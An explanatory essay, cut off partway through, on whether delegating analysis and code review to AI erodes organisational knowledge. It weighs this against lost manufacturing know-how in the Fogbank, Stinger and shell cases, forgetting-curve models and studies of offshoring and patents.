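# Loss of organisational knowledge when cognitive work is handed to AI, and the comparison with offshoring manufacturing

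## The argument that handing work to AI costs an organisation its knowledge

Organisations increasingly give language models work that their employees used to do, such as analysis, drafting, programming and checking. Some executives, economists and engineers argue that these organisations will lose the ability to work without the models. They compare this to how the United States, on a common account, lost manufacturing know-how when its firms moved factories abroad. Others see the change as another case of people using a tool to do a chore.

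In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on generative AI and human skill, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) ask whether teams would do as well as they did before adopting an AI assistant if it stopped for a week. Suppose that two years ago, the senior members of a ten-person software team read every code change before it went live. Now an AI service reads the changes and the engineers approve what it passes. If the service went down for a week, all ten engineers would still know the programming language. But nobody on the team could say whether they could still find a subtle fault in the payment system as quickly as they could two years ago, because nobody has tried.

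### What the team has to know

Institutional knowledge is what an organisation can do because of its people, routines and records together, beyond what any one employee knows. For example, one engineer might remember why the payment code retries a failed transfer three times, while another knows whom to call at the bank. The team's habit of asking both before changing that code is also part of the organisation's knowledge. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, argues that large projects have never been limited only by how fast individuals write code, since people must also coordinate their understanding of the system they are changing.

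Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning practical know-how that people cannot fully write down and that they pass on mainly by working together. The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave the example of riding a bicycle. The equivalent in a firm is the routine, its regular way of getting something done. The economists Nelson and Winter (1982) argue in *An evolutionary theory of economic change* that routines embody a firm's capabilities, and that rivals find them hard to copy because they are largely tacit.

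Levitt and March (1988) point out in *Organizational Learning* that routines can outlive the people who carry them out. Their review also covers the best-known measurements of learning by whole organisations. Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of the nth airframe followed roughly C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a), where C(1) is the cost of the first airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, every doubling of total output cuts the cost by about a fifth. In most studies, accumulated output mattered more than the growing experience of individual workers. Organisational forgetting is the decline of that accumulated experience when practice does not renew it.

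An organisation also needs knowledge of its own to use other people's. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends on what the firm already knows, and it is more than the sum of what its employees can absorb separately, because knowledge also has to be passed between departments. A review written by an AI service is outside information in this sense, so somebody on the team has to know enough to notice when it is wrong.

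Outsourcing means giving work to an outside supplier, while offshoring means moving it to another country, whether or not it stays within the firm. The management scholars Gary Pisano and Willy Shih use the term "industrial commons" for the skills, suppliers and process knowledge that firms in a region share. Because these are shared, one firm's departure can weaken them for its neighbours.

### Five premises

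Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Practice maintains skill. People who stop doing a task get worse at it, and an organisation in which nobody does it loses the routine as well.
2. AI removes practice. When a model does the task, employees do less of the work that made them good at it.
3. Output figures hide the loss, because they count what people and the model produce together.
4. Rebuilding the skill is slow.
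5. The AI will sometimes be missing, wrong or costly, and the organisation will then need the skill.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the model were never unavailable, wrong or expensive, losing a skill would matter about as little as losing the ability to use a slide rule matters to an engineering firm today. If the skill could be rebuilt in an afternoon, the review team would be disrupted for only a day. And if output figures showed the loss, a manager could weigh it against the savings and decide how much of it to accept.

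The claim that AI removes practice is open to dispute. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, argues that people have always moved memory and calculation into artefacts, and that this usually reorganised mental work and created new specialisms without causing a general decline. It adds that this precedent may not apply to generative AI, which writes the explanation and weighs the alternatives itself. Riva and colleagues distinguish between handing over a task and handing over the practice that builds a skill. A reviewer who leaves formatting to the model and uses the saved time for difficult changes may get more practice than before.

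Competition discourages that use of the saved hours. Stackpole's *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency. Here’s how to push back* reports a talk in which Eric So, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a constant pressure to hand more thinking to AI for the sake of efficiency. According to So, employees find the pressure harder to resist when they cannot tell which colleagues are using the tools.

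Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Experiments in which people work with AI and are then tested without it can show whether they come away with skill. Workplace observation can show how much practice people give up, and whether output rises while unassisted skill falls. Case histories of lost production know-how can show how slow it is to rebuild. Statistical studies of firms that moved production abroad bear on a related question, whether a firm that stops making things also gets worse at designing them. Hiring records show whether organisations still take on the beginners who would need the practice. Formal models can't test a premise by themselves, but researchers can use them to work out when the premises together produce a loss that outlasts its cause. Whether the AI will be unavailable, wrong or expensive depends on outages, error rates and prices, which change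 with each generation of models.

### From control rooms to code review

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made most of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may control a plant like a novice, making the output swing around the target instead of bringing it to a new setting with a few smooth actions. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is seldom used. Yet the operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

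Even a well-motivated person cannot keep attending for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The operator must also judge whether the computer is doing its job properly, although it was installed because it does that job better than the operator. Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A decline in the operators' skill can stay hidden in a similar way while the process keeps running to target. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

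Her remedies were a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She considered the problem small where a process is simple and cheap to stop, and recommended letting it stop automatically in those cases. The same condition applies to office work, though the later literature often omits it. Reserve skill is the unassisted ability an organisation can call on when the AI is unavailable or wrong. A team that must repair a live payment system the same night needs a good deal of it, while a review team that can hold back its changes for a week with little harm needs little.

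*The West Forgot How to Make Things*, an essay of April 2026, applies the argument to software and draws a parallel with defence manufacturing. Its author, Stetskov, runs engineering teams in Ukraine and saw the West's shortage of missiles and shells from a country that was waiting for them. Stetskov describes a recurring pattern in which an industry builds a capability over decades, finds a cheaper substitute, lets the supply of trained people dwindle and discovers the loss in a crisis. In defence, the substitute was the peace dividend, and the loss became apparent when, for example, Stinger missile production was slow to restart and American weapons makers had trouble reproducing Fogbank, a warhead material. In software, Stetskov argues, the substitute is AI. A beginner needs three to five years to become a competent mid-level engineer and five to eight to become a senior one, and Stetskov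 argues that neither money nor AI can shorten this. Stetskov's own teams document everything, but Stetskov concedes that the documents work because their readers have the expertise to act on them.

The two cases are less alike than the essay suggests. The Pentagon had bought no new Stingers for twenty years, so the work of making them had stopped. A software team that uses an AI service still ships code, and its engineers still specify, test and repair it. The analogy cannot show whether this is the right kind of practice for maintaining their knowledge. The time it takes to train a senior engineer from nothing is also a poor estimate of how long out-of-practice senior engineers need to recover their skills. *The Fogbank Problem* (2026), a reply to the essay, repeats the claim that rebuilding specialised knowledge takes at least five to ten years regardless of spending, but accepts that software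 has a shorter cycle time than defence. Stetskov's own doubt is that by 2031 the models may be good enough that the missing engineers do not matter.

A month later, Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, shifted the focus from engineers losing their skills to their managers. He argues that managers see AI's plausible output and infer that it has replaced the underlying capability, so they hire less, run leaner teams and rely more on outside platforms. Less visible problems then build up, as work needs more checking, tacit knowledge is lost and fewer apprentices are taken on. As many firms do the same, the whole economy becomes more fragile. Rohde calls the mistaken inference masking and the slow decline in capability that it hides erosion. He calls the result capability debt, by analogy with the technical debt programmers take on when they choose a quick fix and put off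 the cleanup. Managers get into it easily, he argues, because the savings from a hiring freeze appear in this quarter's figures, while nobody can trace a shortage of experienced maintainers five years later to any one decision.

Rohde synthesises other people's findings and presents no new data. His main field evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Models have improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown is a poor guide to productivity today. The programmers' misjudgement supports his argument better, because people who misread a tool's effect on their speed may also misread its effect on their skill. Rohde accepts that AI often complements human work, especially in teams with strong engineering practices, but he objects to firms using it to justify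 thinner staffing and weaker training. His argument would largely not apply to a firm that adopts the tools, keeps hiring juniors and sets aside time for review.

### Knowledge that vanishes and knowledge that changes hands

People who worry about this loss differ on whether the knowledge disappears or moves elsewhere. Stetskov expects that when the present generation of engineers retires, their knowledge will be lost without passing to the AI. The offshoring comparison usually implies that the knowledge moved to the factory abroad. There are signs of a similar transfer to AI. In one customer-support operation that Riva and colleagues discuss, the assistant had learned from the best performers' messages and helped newer agents improve faster. Some of what those performers knew is now in the tool. If an outside provider controls it, the employer may have to pay for access to methods that came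 from its own staff. Rohde adds that firms build their workflows and customised models around one provider's interface, which can make leaving even harder than leaving an ordinary cloud service.

A customer with enough money and bargaining power may be able to buy back knowledge that its supplier holds, but not knowledge that nobody holds. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that buying knowledge back is harder than it sounds even when there is a seller. Much of the relevant knowledge is tacit and specific to the firm, new technical staff take considerable time to become useful, and the firm needs insiders who know its peculiarities before it can make use of outsiders. Cohen and Levinthal also describe an extreme case called lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, partly because it no longer understands the signs that it should start again.

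Riva and colleagues argue that whether knowledge is held in people or in artefacts matters less than how well the organisation can access, control, verify and transfer it. By that standard, a well-documented model that the organisation runs on its own machines could be a safer store of knowledge than one irreplaceable employee.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill by a person or organisation, as when the senior engineer on the review team no longer spots faults quickly. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work through which people learn it, as with the graduate who joined the team after the AI service arrived and has never reviewed a change alone. The term "never-skilling" comes from recent work on medical education, but Bainbridge had already reported the concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills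 of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Investigators can detect deskilling by giving the same person the same test before and after they start using the tool. A graduate who trained with the tool has no earlier skill to measure, so they must be compared with similar people who trained without it. Recovery probably differs too, since a lapsed expert is relearning and the graduate is learning for the first time, perhaps with nobody left to teach them. An organisation can therefore lose a capability without any individual losing skill, if its senior reviewers stay skilled until they retire but nobody has learned to replace them.

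### What a productivity figure leaves out

Riva and colleagues separate three objects that an investigator can assess. The right-hand column below applies them to the review team.

| Object | What to assess | On the review team |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | Performance without AI, retention, use of the skill on new problems, detection of errors | Does an engineer working alone find a fault that nobody has pointed out? |
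| The organisation | Transfer of knowledge between teams, continuity when staff leave, variety of solutions | Do reviews stay as good after the payment expert resigns? |
| The human–AI system | Joint output, reliability, quality of oversight, dependence on the tool | Do engineers and service together let fewer faults through, and do the engineers notice when the service fails? |

Most existing studies measure individuals over periods of minutes to weeks, and researchers largely infer the effects on organisations from these results. Firms mostly track the joint output of people and AI.

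Assisted performance is how well people do a task with the AI available, and unassisted performance is how well they do it without. Suppose the ten engineers could review 100 changes a week to a given standard before the service arrived, and now review 180 with it. Without it, they might now manage 110, if the tool has taught them something, but they could equally manage 100 or 50. A rise to 200 next year would not show which, because a better model can raise the total while the engineers get worse. There is some evidence for both gains and losses in unassisted performance. The customer-support agents kept part of their gains when their system went down, whereas *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University expects that deskilling "will be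 visible only in hindsight" (*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Communications of the ACM). That is likely where an organisation records only assisted output.

A score of 50 during the outage would still not establish a lasting loss. People who have just had a tool taken away may do badly for a few days because they are discouraged or not yet used to the new conditions, a caution that Riva and colleagues attach to experiments with immediate withdrawal. A capability loss is lasting if unassisted performance has fallen and the organisation cannot restore it to its earlier level in the time, or at the cost, the task allows. Let U₀ be unassisted performance before adoption, U₁ the same measure afterwards, R the time the organisation needs to regain U₀ once practice resumes, and T the time available. On the time criterion, the loss is lasting when U₁ is below U₀ and R is greater than T.

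Under this definition, the verdict depends on the task. A recovery time of three weeks is harmless for a team preparing next year's release but ruinous for one that must restore payments by morning. The definition also allows for hysteresis, in which removing the cause of a change does not by itself undo the change. If the review team cancels the AI service after its experienced reviewers have left, the remaining staff will resume practice without them as teachers, and R may be many times longer than it would have been a year earlier. To find out, the team would need to test itself before adopting the service, again without the service after adoption, and repeatedly as practice resumes.

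## Case histories of lost production know-how

The premise that skills are slow to rebuild rests largely on stories of factories that struggled to restart. The best known come from American weapons production, and the essay *The West Forgot How to Make Things* retells two of them. Auditors and manufacturers have described these episodes in enough detail to separate lost knowledge from other causes of delay, such as missing buildings, obsolete parts and machines that never worked.

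### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the factory, keeping only a pilot plant for small test batches. It needed Fogbank again in 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's service life.

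*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that NNSA had kept few records of the process, that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and that the factory was gone. NNSA recognised the risk at the outset and made a sensible plan to open a new factory early enough for two years of trial production, use the pilot plant for experiments in the meantime, and consider a substitute material.

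The new factory opened about a year late, after a dispute over safety rules and a construction schedule with no slack. NNSA let work at the pilot plant lapse after 2003 because it had moved the money to other warheads. When the work resumed in 2004, NNSA paid for only part of what was planned. It had dropped the substitute early on, partly because the Navy preferred a proven material and partly because NNSA was confident it could repeat what it had done before. NNSA had itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

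In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained the fault in its journal, quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new factory made Fogbank purer than the original. But the warhead design depended on an impurity that the old purification method had left behind. Nobody had documented or controlled it, because nobody had known it mattered. Once the new team understood its role, they added the impurity deliberately and monitored the amount.

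The organisation that made Fogbank lost a routine that worked for reasons none of its members understood. A retired chemist called back to Y-12 could probably not have named the impurity the process depended on, so the case is a poor example of lost tacit knowledge, although it is often cited as one. Keeping the old process running would have preserved the routine, whereas better record-keeping might not have. The new team ended up understanding the material better than the people who first made it.

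GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. A widely repeated total of $92 million counts the substitute twice.

Eight years passed between the decision to make Fogbank again and its successful production, but relearning at full scale took about two years, which is what NNSA had originally allowed. Full-scale practice could not resume until the new factory opened, around the spring of 2006, and NNSA dates successful production to the spring of 2008. GAO observed that the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme, and it blamed poor risk management.

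NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had needed to recreate a production line it had chosen to close, and that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the job. The denial is hard to reconcile with the fact that staff had to piece the process together from archives. But much of the delay would have occurred even if the agency had kept all its knowledge, because it would still have had to build a factory.

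NNSA finished producing the refurbished warheads in December 2018, according to its *W76-1 Life Extension Program* (2019). Y-12 has since recovered another lost material. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that in November 2026 NNSA qualified the plant to make "binary" alloy, used in the casings around key warhead components, for the first time in 20 years. The length of the gap is weak evidence of how hard the alloy was to relearn, because the government had an old stock to draw on during those two decades.

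### Stinger missiles

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile made by Raytheon. The United States sent Ukraine nearly 2,000 of them from its own stocks in the first sixteen months of the war and then had to replace them. Wes Kremer, Raytheon's president, said the missile had been out of production for 20 years. In Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023), he described bringing back retired employees in their seventies to teach new employees to build it, and pulling test equipment out of warehouses.

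The production line had not been idle for all of that time. Janes (2022) reported that the Pentagon had bought no Stingers for about 18 years, but that Raytheon was making some for a foreign customer. According to AFP's *Raytheon will not resume mass production of Stinger missiles until 2023* (2022), Raytheon had stopped production before that $340 million order arrived in the summer of 2021. The maker of the missile's rocket motors had kept producing them throughout. Its owner, L3Harris (2024), says that its Arkansas plant had built about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors since production moved there in 2007, for foreign buyers and to extend the life of the Army's existing missiles. Production of different parts of the Stinger had therefore lapsed for very different lengths of time.

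Retirees could supply the assembly skills, but some electronic components were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign circuit cards and parts of the seeker, the unit in the nose that finds the target. Automating the work would have required Raytheon to redesign the whole seeker and put the weapon through a lengthy certification, so employees continued to fit the nose cone by hand, as their predecessors had four decades earlier.

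Kremer expected the first missiles to come off the line after about 30 months, largely because of the time needed to set up the factory and train its staff. The Army ordered 1,700 missiles in May 2022, and the Pentagon expected them to arrive in 2026. Raytheon announced that month that its contract was worth $624 million for 1,300 missiles, including engineering work on obsolete parts. That figure includes the cost of relearning how to make the missiles, which cannot be separated from the price of the missiles themselves.

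By July 2026 Raytheon had announced that it would double Stinger production with European partners (Raytheon, 2026). The German firm Diehl Defence will make the guidance section, and workers in the Netherlands will assemble and test the missiles. Diehl had made Stinger parts under an earlier contract, so Raytheon is drawing on a foreign partner's experience. The announcement gives no figure for current output or for deliveries against the 2022 order.

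### Artillery shells

The US never stopped making artillery shells. The Army was producing 14,500 a month for its 155 mm howitzers when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). It set a target of 100,000 a month by October 2025. Congress provided around $6 billion, double what the Army had requested, according to Defense Daily's *Bush*, which reported on a briefing by Doug Bush, the Army's acquisition chief. In June 2025 the Army said it was making 40,000 a month and expected to reach its target only a few months late.

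The Pentagon's Inspector General found that US output of 155 mm shells was 36,000 a month in March 2026. Making a shell takes two main steps, forging the steel body and filling it with explosive. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) quotes the Inspector General's finding that the supply of steel bodies was limiting production.

Much of the shortfall comes from one factory in Mesquite, Texas. The contractor, General Dynamics, opened it in May 2024 with close to $500 million of Army money, and the Army was counting on it for 30,000 shell bodies a month. By March 2026 it had not produced one that met the specification (Altman, 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). General Dynamics had made the same parts in Scranton, Pennsylvania, for 20 years, but for Mesquite it bought equipment designed for an older shell and adapted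 it to the current one, which is slightly longer and heavier. Army officials knew the process was unproven but accepted the risk because the machines were available immediately.

General Dynamics thus had two decades of practice and still failed when it changed the machinery. Part of its know-how may have been specific to the Scranton equipment and the people who ran it, although Scranton officials also complained about the company's maintenance and timeliness there. Either way, Mesquite is poor evidence of forgetting, because nobody had ever known how to make that shell on those machines. General Dynamics has agreed to invest more, reportedly $200 million, and to replace the equipment supplied by a Turkish partner. The Inspector General expects the other three metal-parts plants to reach only 71,000 shells a month without Mesquite. The filling plants are on track to handle 140,000 a month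 by December 2027.

Europe had a similar shortage. In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months, but delivered only about half by the deadline. Expansion went faster where an experienced firm built beside its existing plant. Rheinmetall, a German manufacturer, broke ground on a shell factory at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025, with a planned output of 350,000 shells a year by 2027.

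These capabilities declined because the government stopped ordering Fogbank and Stingers and ordered shells at a peacetime rate, not because a firm had moved its factory abroad. Foreign suppliers were involved mainly in the attempts at recovery, which have yet to succeed in the Netherlands and have so far failed in Texas. The cases are therefore evidence about what happens when work stops or shrinks. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when work continues somewhere else, which is the situation people have in mind when they compare AI with offshoring.

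### Importing the expertise

A chip factory in Phoenix, Arizona, comes closer to the offshoring case. American firms never stopped making chips, and Intel makes advanced ones in the Phoenix area. But by 2020, contract manufacturing of the most advanced processors, which companies such as Apple and Nvidia design but do not make, had become concentrated in Taiwan. In May 2020, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, announced that it would build a $12 billion factory in Phoenix and start production in 2024.

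TSMC was already using the process knowledge every day in Taiwan, but in Arizona it did not have enough people who could install the equipment. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025 for this reason and said it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. It had already sent hundreds of American engineers to learn in its Taiwanese factories. Volume production began at the end of 2024, about four and a half years after TSMC announced the plant, and the company has said that the share of usable chips is comparable to that of its Taiwanese plants.

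By March 2025 TSMC's planned investment in Arizona had grown to $165 billion, supported by $6.6 billion in federal grants. In January 2026 the company expected its second factory there to begin volume production in the second half of 2027. The case suggests that a country can restore production fairly quickly if an organisation that still does the work is willing to teach others, but NNSA had no such organisation to learn from for Fogbank.

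However, TSMC still develops its new processes in Taiwan, so staff in Arizona can run a process but cannot yet develop the next one. Production that returns can also cost more than it did before. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, estimated in 2022 that chips cost about 50% more to make in the United States than in Taiwan, based on a plant the company had run in Washington State for some 25 years. Because the gap persisted after so much practice, it is more likely to reflect wages, suppliers and building costs than inexperience.

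### Measuring how fast experience fades

The case histories give dates and sums of money, but not the rate at which know-how was lost. To estimate that rate, researchers need production records from a firm whose output fell.

In the ordinary learning curve, C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a), total output n can never fall, so a factory that closes for ten years reopens at exactly the cost it had reached before. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace the total with a stock of experience that shrinks unless production renews it:

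E(t) = d × E(t−1) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the stock of experience in month t, q(t) is that month's output, and d is the share of last month's stock that survives. Unit cost is proportional to E(t)^(−a). If d is 1, no experience is lost and the formula reduces to the ordinary learning curve.

Suppose a factory loses 5% of its experience each month, so that d is 0.95, and that a is again 0.32 (an "80%" curve, because unit cost falls to 80% of its previous level when experience doubles). If the factory stops for a year, q is zero throughout and the stock of experience shrinks to 0.95^12, or 54%, of its original level. Unit cost at the restart is about 22% higher than before the stop, since 0.54^(−0.32) is about 1.22.

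The same formula gives the time a factory needs to recover from a stoppage. With steady output, a factory's know-how eventually reaches a level at which each month's gain replaces each month's loss. With d at 0.95, that level is q/(1 − d), or 20 months' worth of output, however many decades the factory has been open. A year-long stoppage reduces it to 10.8 months' worth. If the factory resumes at its old rate, its unit cost is still about 10% above the old level after one year and 5% above it after two. At twice the old rate, it returns to its old unit cost in eight months.

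Factories also lose know-how when they cut production without stopping it. A factory that permanently halves its output eventually has half the stock of experience and a unit cost 25% higher. An organisation that gave half its analysis or code review to an AI service would be in a similar position if those skills faded as assembly experience does, but production data cannot establish whether they do.

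Economists have estimated how quickly manufacturers lose production experience in building aircraft and ships. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) used Lockheed's labour records for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner with a production run of 250. Output collapsed in the mid-1970s and later picked up, and the labour needed for each aircraft rose during the slump. The ordinary learning curve cannot produce such a rise because it assumes that experience is never lost. Benkard estimated that about 61% of Lockheed's experience survived from one year to the next, a loss of roughly 4% a month. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next.

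In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated that American yards building Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War, kept only about 75% of their experience from one month to the next. At that rate, about 3% would be left after a year without production. Thompson (2007) studied the same shipyards in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and estimated a much smaller loss of roughly 4 to 6% a month.

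The table shows the effect of stopping production for a year under each of these estimates. The last column applies the same 80% curve to all of them so that they can be compared, although the studies estimated their own curves.

| Estimate | Monthly loss | Experience left after a year | Rise in unit cost on an 80% curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1011 (Benkard) | about 4% | 61% | 17% |
| Liberty ships (Argote, Beckman and Epple) | about 25% | 3% | 204% |
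| Liberty ships (Thompson) | about 4–6% | 48–61% | 17–27% |

Two studies of the same ships can disagree this much because nobody observes experience directly. Researchers infer forgetting when productivity follows recent output more closely than total output. At a loss of 25% a month, the stock of experience never exceeds about four months' worth of steady production, so the first estimate implies that only the last few months mattered. The same pattern can also arise without forgetting, because a busy yard spreads its fixed staff over more ships, and a yard switching to another type of vessel uses labour that does not show up in finished Liberty ships. Thompson had earlier shown that new equipment accounted for much of the productivity growth in these yards that others had attributed to learning. His later estimate for ships is close to Benkard's for aircraft, so a loss of around 5% a month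 is a more reasonable working figure for heavy assembly than 25%.

At that rate, forgetting is expensive but gradual, and practice reverses it. With Fogbank, however, NNSA for a time got no usable material at all, rather than a more expensive supply, because one unknown condition was missing. A smooth curve cannot represent that kind of failure. It also treats experience as a single quantity, so it cannot distinguish a factory that has lost half of every skill from one that has lost a single skill entirely.

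### The restarts that nobody wrote up

Investigators and reporters seek out restarts that went badly. GAO says that NNSA faced numerous technical challenges in refurbishing its weapons and that the audit concentrated on two of the most significant. The W76 programme needed many other parts and materials, and those that caused no trouble have no code names known to outsiders. If a hundred factories reopened after a long stop and ninety were running normally within a few months, the published histories would mostly describe the other ten, and a reader would conclude that recovery takes years.

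Case histories can therefore show that slow recovery happens, and sometimes why, but not how often it happens or how long recovery usually takes. Measuring that would require a list of restarts chosen without regard to outcome, recording for each one how long the work had stopped, how many experienced people were left, and whether the equipment and suppliers had survived. Such a list would also help to separate the effects of lost knowledge from those of lost equipment and suppliers. In the Fogbank and Stinger cases, experienced people left during the same years that the factory closed or components went off the market, so nobody can say how long recovery would have taken if only the people had been missing.

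The production studies avoid part of this problem because they use the records of every ship or aircraft, not only the troubled ones. But they can include only organisations that kept producing, because a firm that lost so much know-how that it never restarted has no later costs to measure.

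## Statistical studies of firms that moved production abroad

Production of Fogbank stopped, but offshored production continues in another country, and the firm usually still designs and sells the product at home. Economists have tracked thousands of these firms through customs, patent and tax records to find out whether those that make less at home also invent less there.

### The decline in American factory jobs

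Manufacturing employment in the United States peaked at about 19.5 million jobs in June 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and was 17.3 million in 2000. It then fell by a third, to 11.5 million in early 2010, and had recovered only to about 12.9 million by 2023. The Federal Reserve's index of manufacturing production roughly doubled between 1979 and 2007, but had not regained its 2007 peak by 2024.

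Economists disagree about how many manufacturing jobs were lost to trade. Factories were making more with fewer people, which suggests that machines replaced workers. Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University attributed almost 88% of the jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to higher productivity. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas that faced different levels of competition from Chinese imports, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to that competition.

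Susan Houseman of the Upjohn Institute objects that the productivity figures are misleading because so much of the growth came from computers. Official statisticians record a faster computer as more output, even if the factory ships no more machines. Bernard, Fort and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Globalization*, note that computers and electronics accounted for most of the growth in real US manufacturing output from 2000 to 2007, while imports of the same goods from China rose sharply. Total measured output could therefore grow while many industries stagnated.

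The cause of the job losses matters for know-how as well as for wages. Automating a factory and moving it abroad both reduce the number of jobs at home. After automation, the firm's engineers still have a production line to learn from, but after a move abroad they may not.

### The claim that invention follows the factory

Pisano and Shih (2009), in *Restoring American Competitiveness*, describe how outsourcing can wear away an industrial commons, a term they took from the land villagers once shared for grazing. The decline starts when a large firm outsources an activity and gains a cost advantage, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Experienced people move away and students avoid the field. Eventually too little work is left to support specialist suppliers, and they leave too.

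The loss then spreads from making things to designing them. Process engineers, who work out how to manufacture a product, need daily contact with a factory to maintain their expertise. Without these engineers, a company finds it hard to research new processes, and it can't develop the products that depend on them. Pisano and Shih conclude that a rich country cannot give up manufacturing and rely on design alone.

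They trace this sequence in personal computers. In the late 1980s American brands gave Asian contractors only the assembly of circuit boards, which looked safe because the brands kept the designs. The contractors had thin margins and wanted better-paid work, so they took on assembling whole computers, then managing the supply chain, then the detailed engineering. By 2009 they were designing and making nearly all Windows laptops.

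Amazon's Kindle 2, an e-reader designed in California, is their example of how one loss leads to another. Its battery, case and controller board came from China, its wireless card from South Korea and its electronic-paper display from Taiwan. Manufacturers had developed the expertise to make such displays by producing flat-panel LCD screens, an industry that had moved to Asia along with semiconductor manufacturing. American firms had therefore lost the chance to make electronic paper through earlier decisions about other products.

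The Kindle is good evidence that losing one industry can stop a country from manufacturing a later product. It is weaker evidence about invention, since Amazon still designed the device in California. Pisano and Shih picked their cases to illustrate their argument and did not count how often design stayed in a country after production moved abroad. Apple had outsourced its manufacturing but kept first-rate designers in the United States, and they treated it as an exception and wondered how long it could last. *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?* (Branstetter, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Apple and Nvidia as companies that moved away from manufacturing and became technological leaders.

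*Colocation of Production and Innovation* (2020), by Teresa Fort, Wolfgang Keller and colleagues, studies where American firms locate their factories and research sites. Branstetter and colleagues regard it as indirect support for Pisano and Shih. But a firm with a difficult product may invent a great deal and also choose to keep its researchers near the production line, so the nearness need not be what makes it inventive. To find out what happens when a firm moves its factory away, researchers need a case in which something outside the firm's control prompted the move.

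### Patents and research spending after production moves

Simply comparing firms that offshore with firms that don't can hide any harm from offshoring. A company with a popular product opens a plant in China to add capacity, and it also spends more on developing the product. Branstetter and colleagues found that, if anything, offshoring and patenting tended to rise together slightly among Taiwanese electronics firms.

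The researchers then used a change in Taiwanese law to test whether offshoring caused changes in invention. Taiwan had restricted its firms' investment in China during the 1990s. In November 2001 a new government removed 122 high-tech products, including laptops and mobile phones, from the list of prohibited investments, while others, such as aircraft engine components, stayed on it. The researchers had data on 484 firms and 181 product categories. They measured offshoring by the exports of the firms' Chinese subsidiaries, and invention by the firms' US patents, which they matched to products using keywords.

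China's exports of the newly permitted products surged, and the firms' patenting in the related technologies grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. The estimates imply that a 10% increase in offshoring reduced the number of new patents by about 4 to 5%. The effect was visible by 2003 and lasted until at least 2011, when the data end. Giving more weight to frequently cited patents did not weaken the effect, so the firms had not merely stopped patenting trivial ideas.

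The result depends on the comparison group. Patenting in the liberalised products fell clearly behind patenting in products that stayed restricted throughout, but not significantly behind patenting in products that Taiwan had never restricted. Branstetter and colleagues suggest that firms had already adjusted their research on the never-restricted products. That may be right, but the finding then depends on the comparison with products that the government kept restricted largely for reasons of defence, treaties and infrastructure, and patenting in those might have taken a different course anyway. The researchers also compared the Taiwanese firms with Japanese and Korean firms working in the liberalised technologies. The Taiwanese firms added fewer patents, although the gap was no longer statistically significant by 2011.

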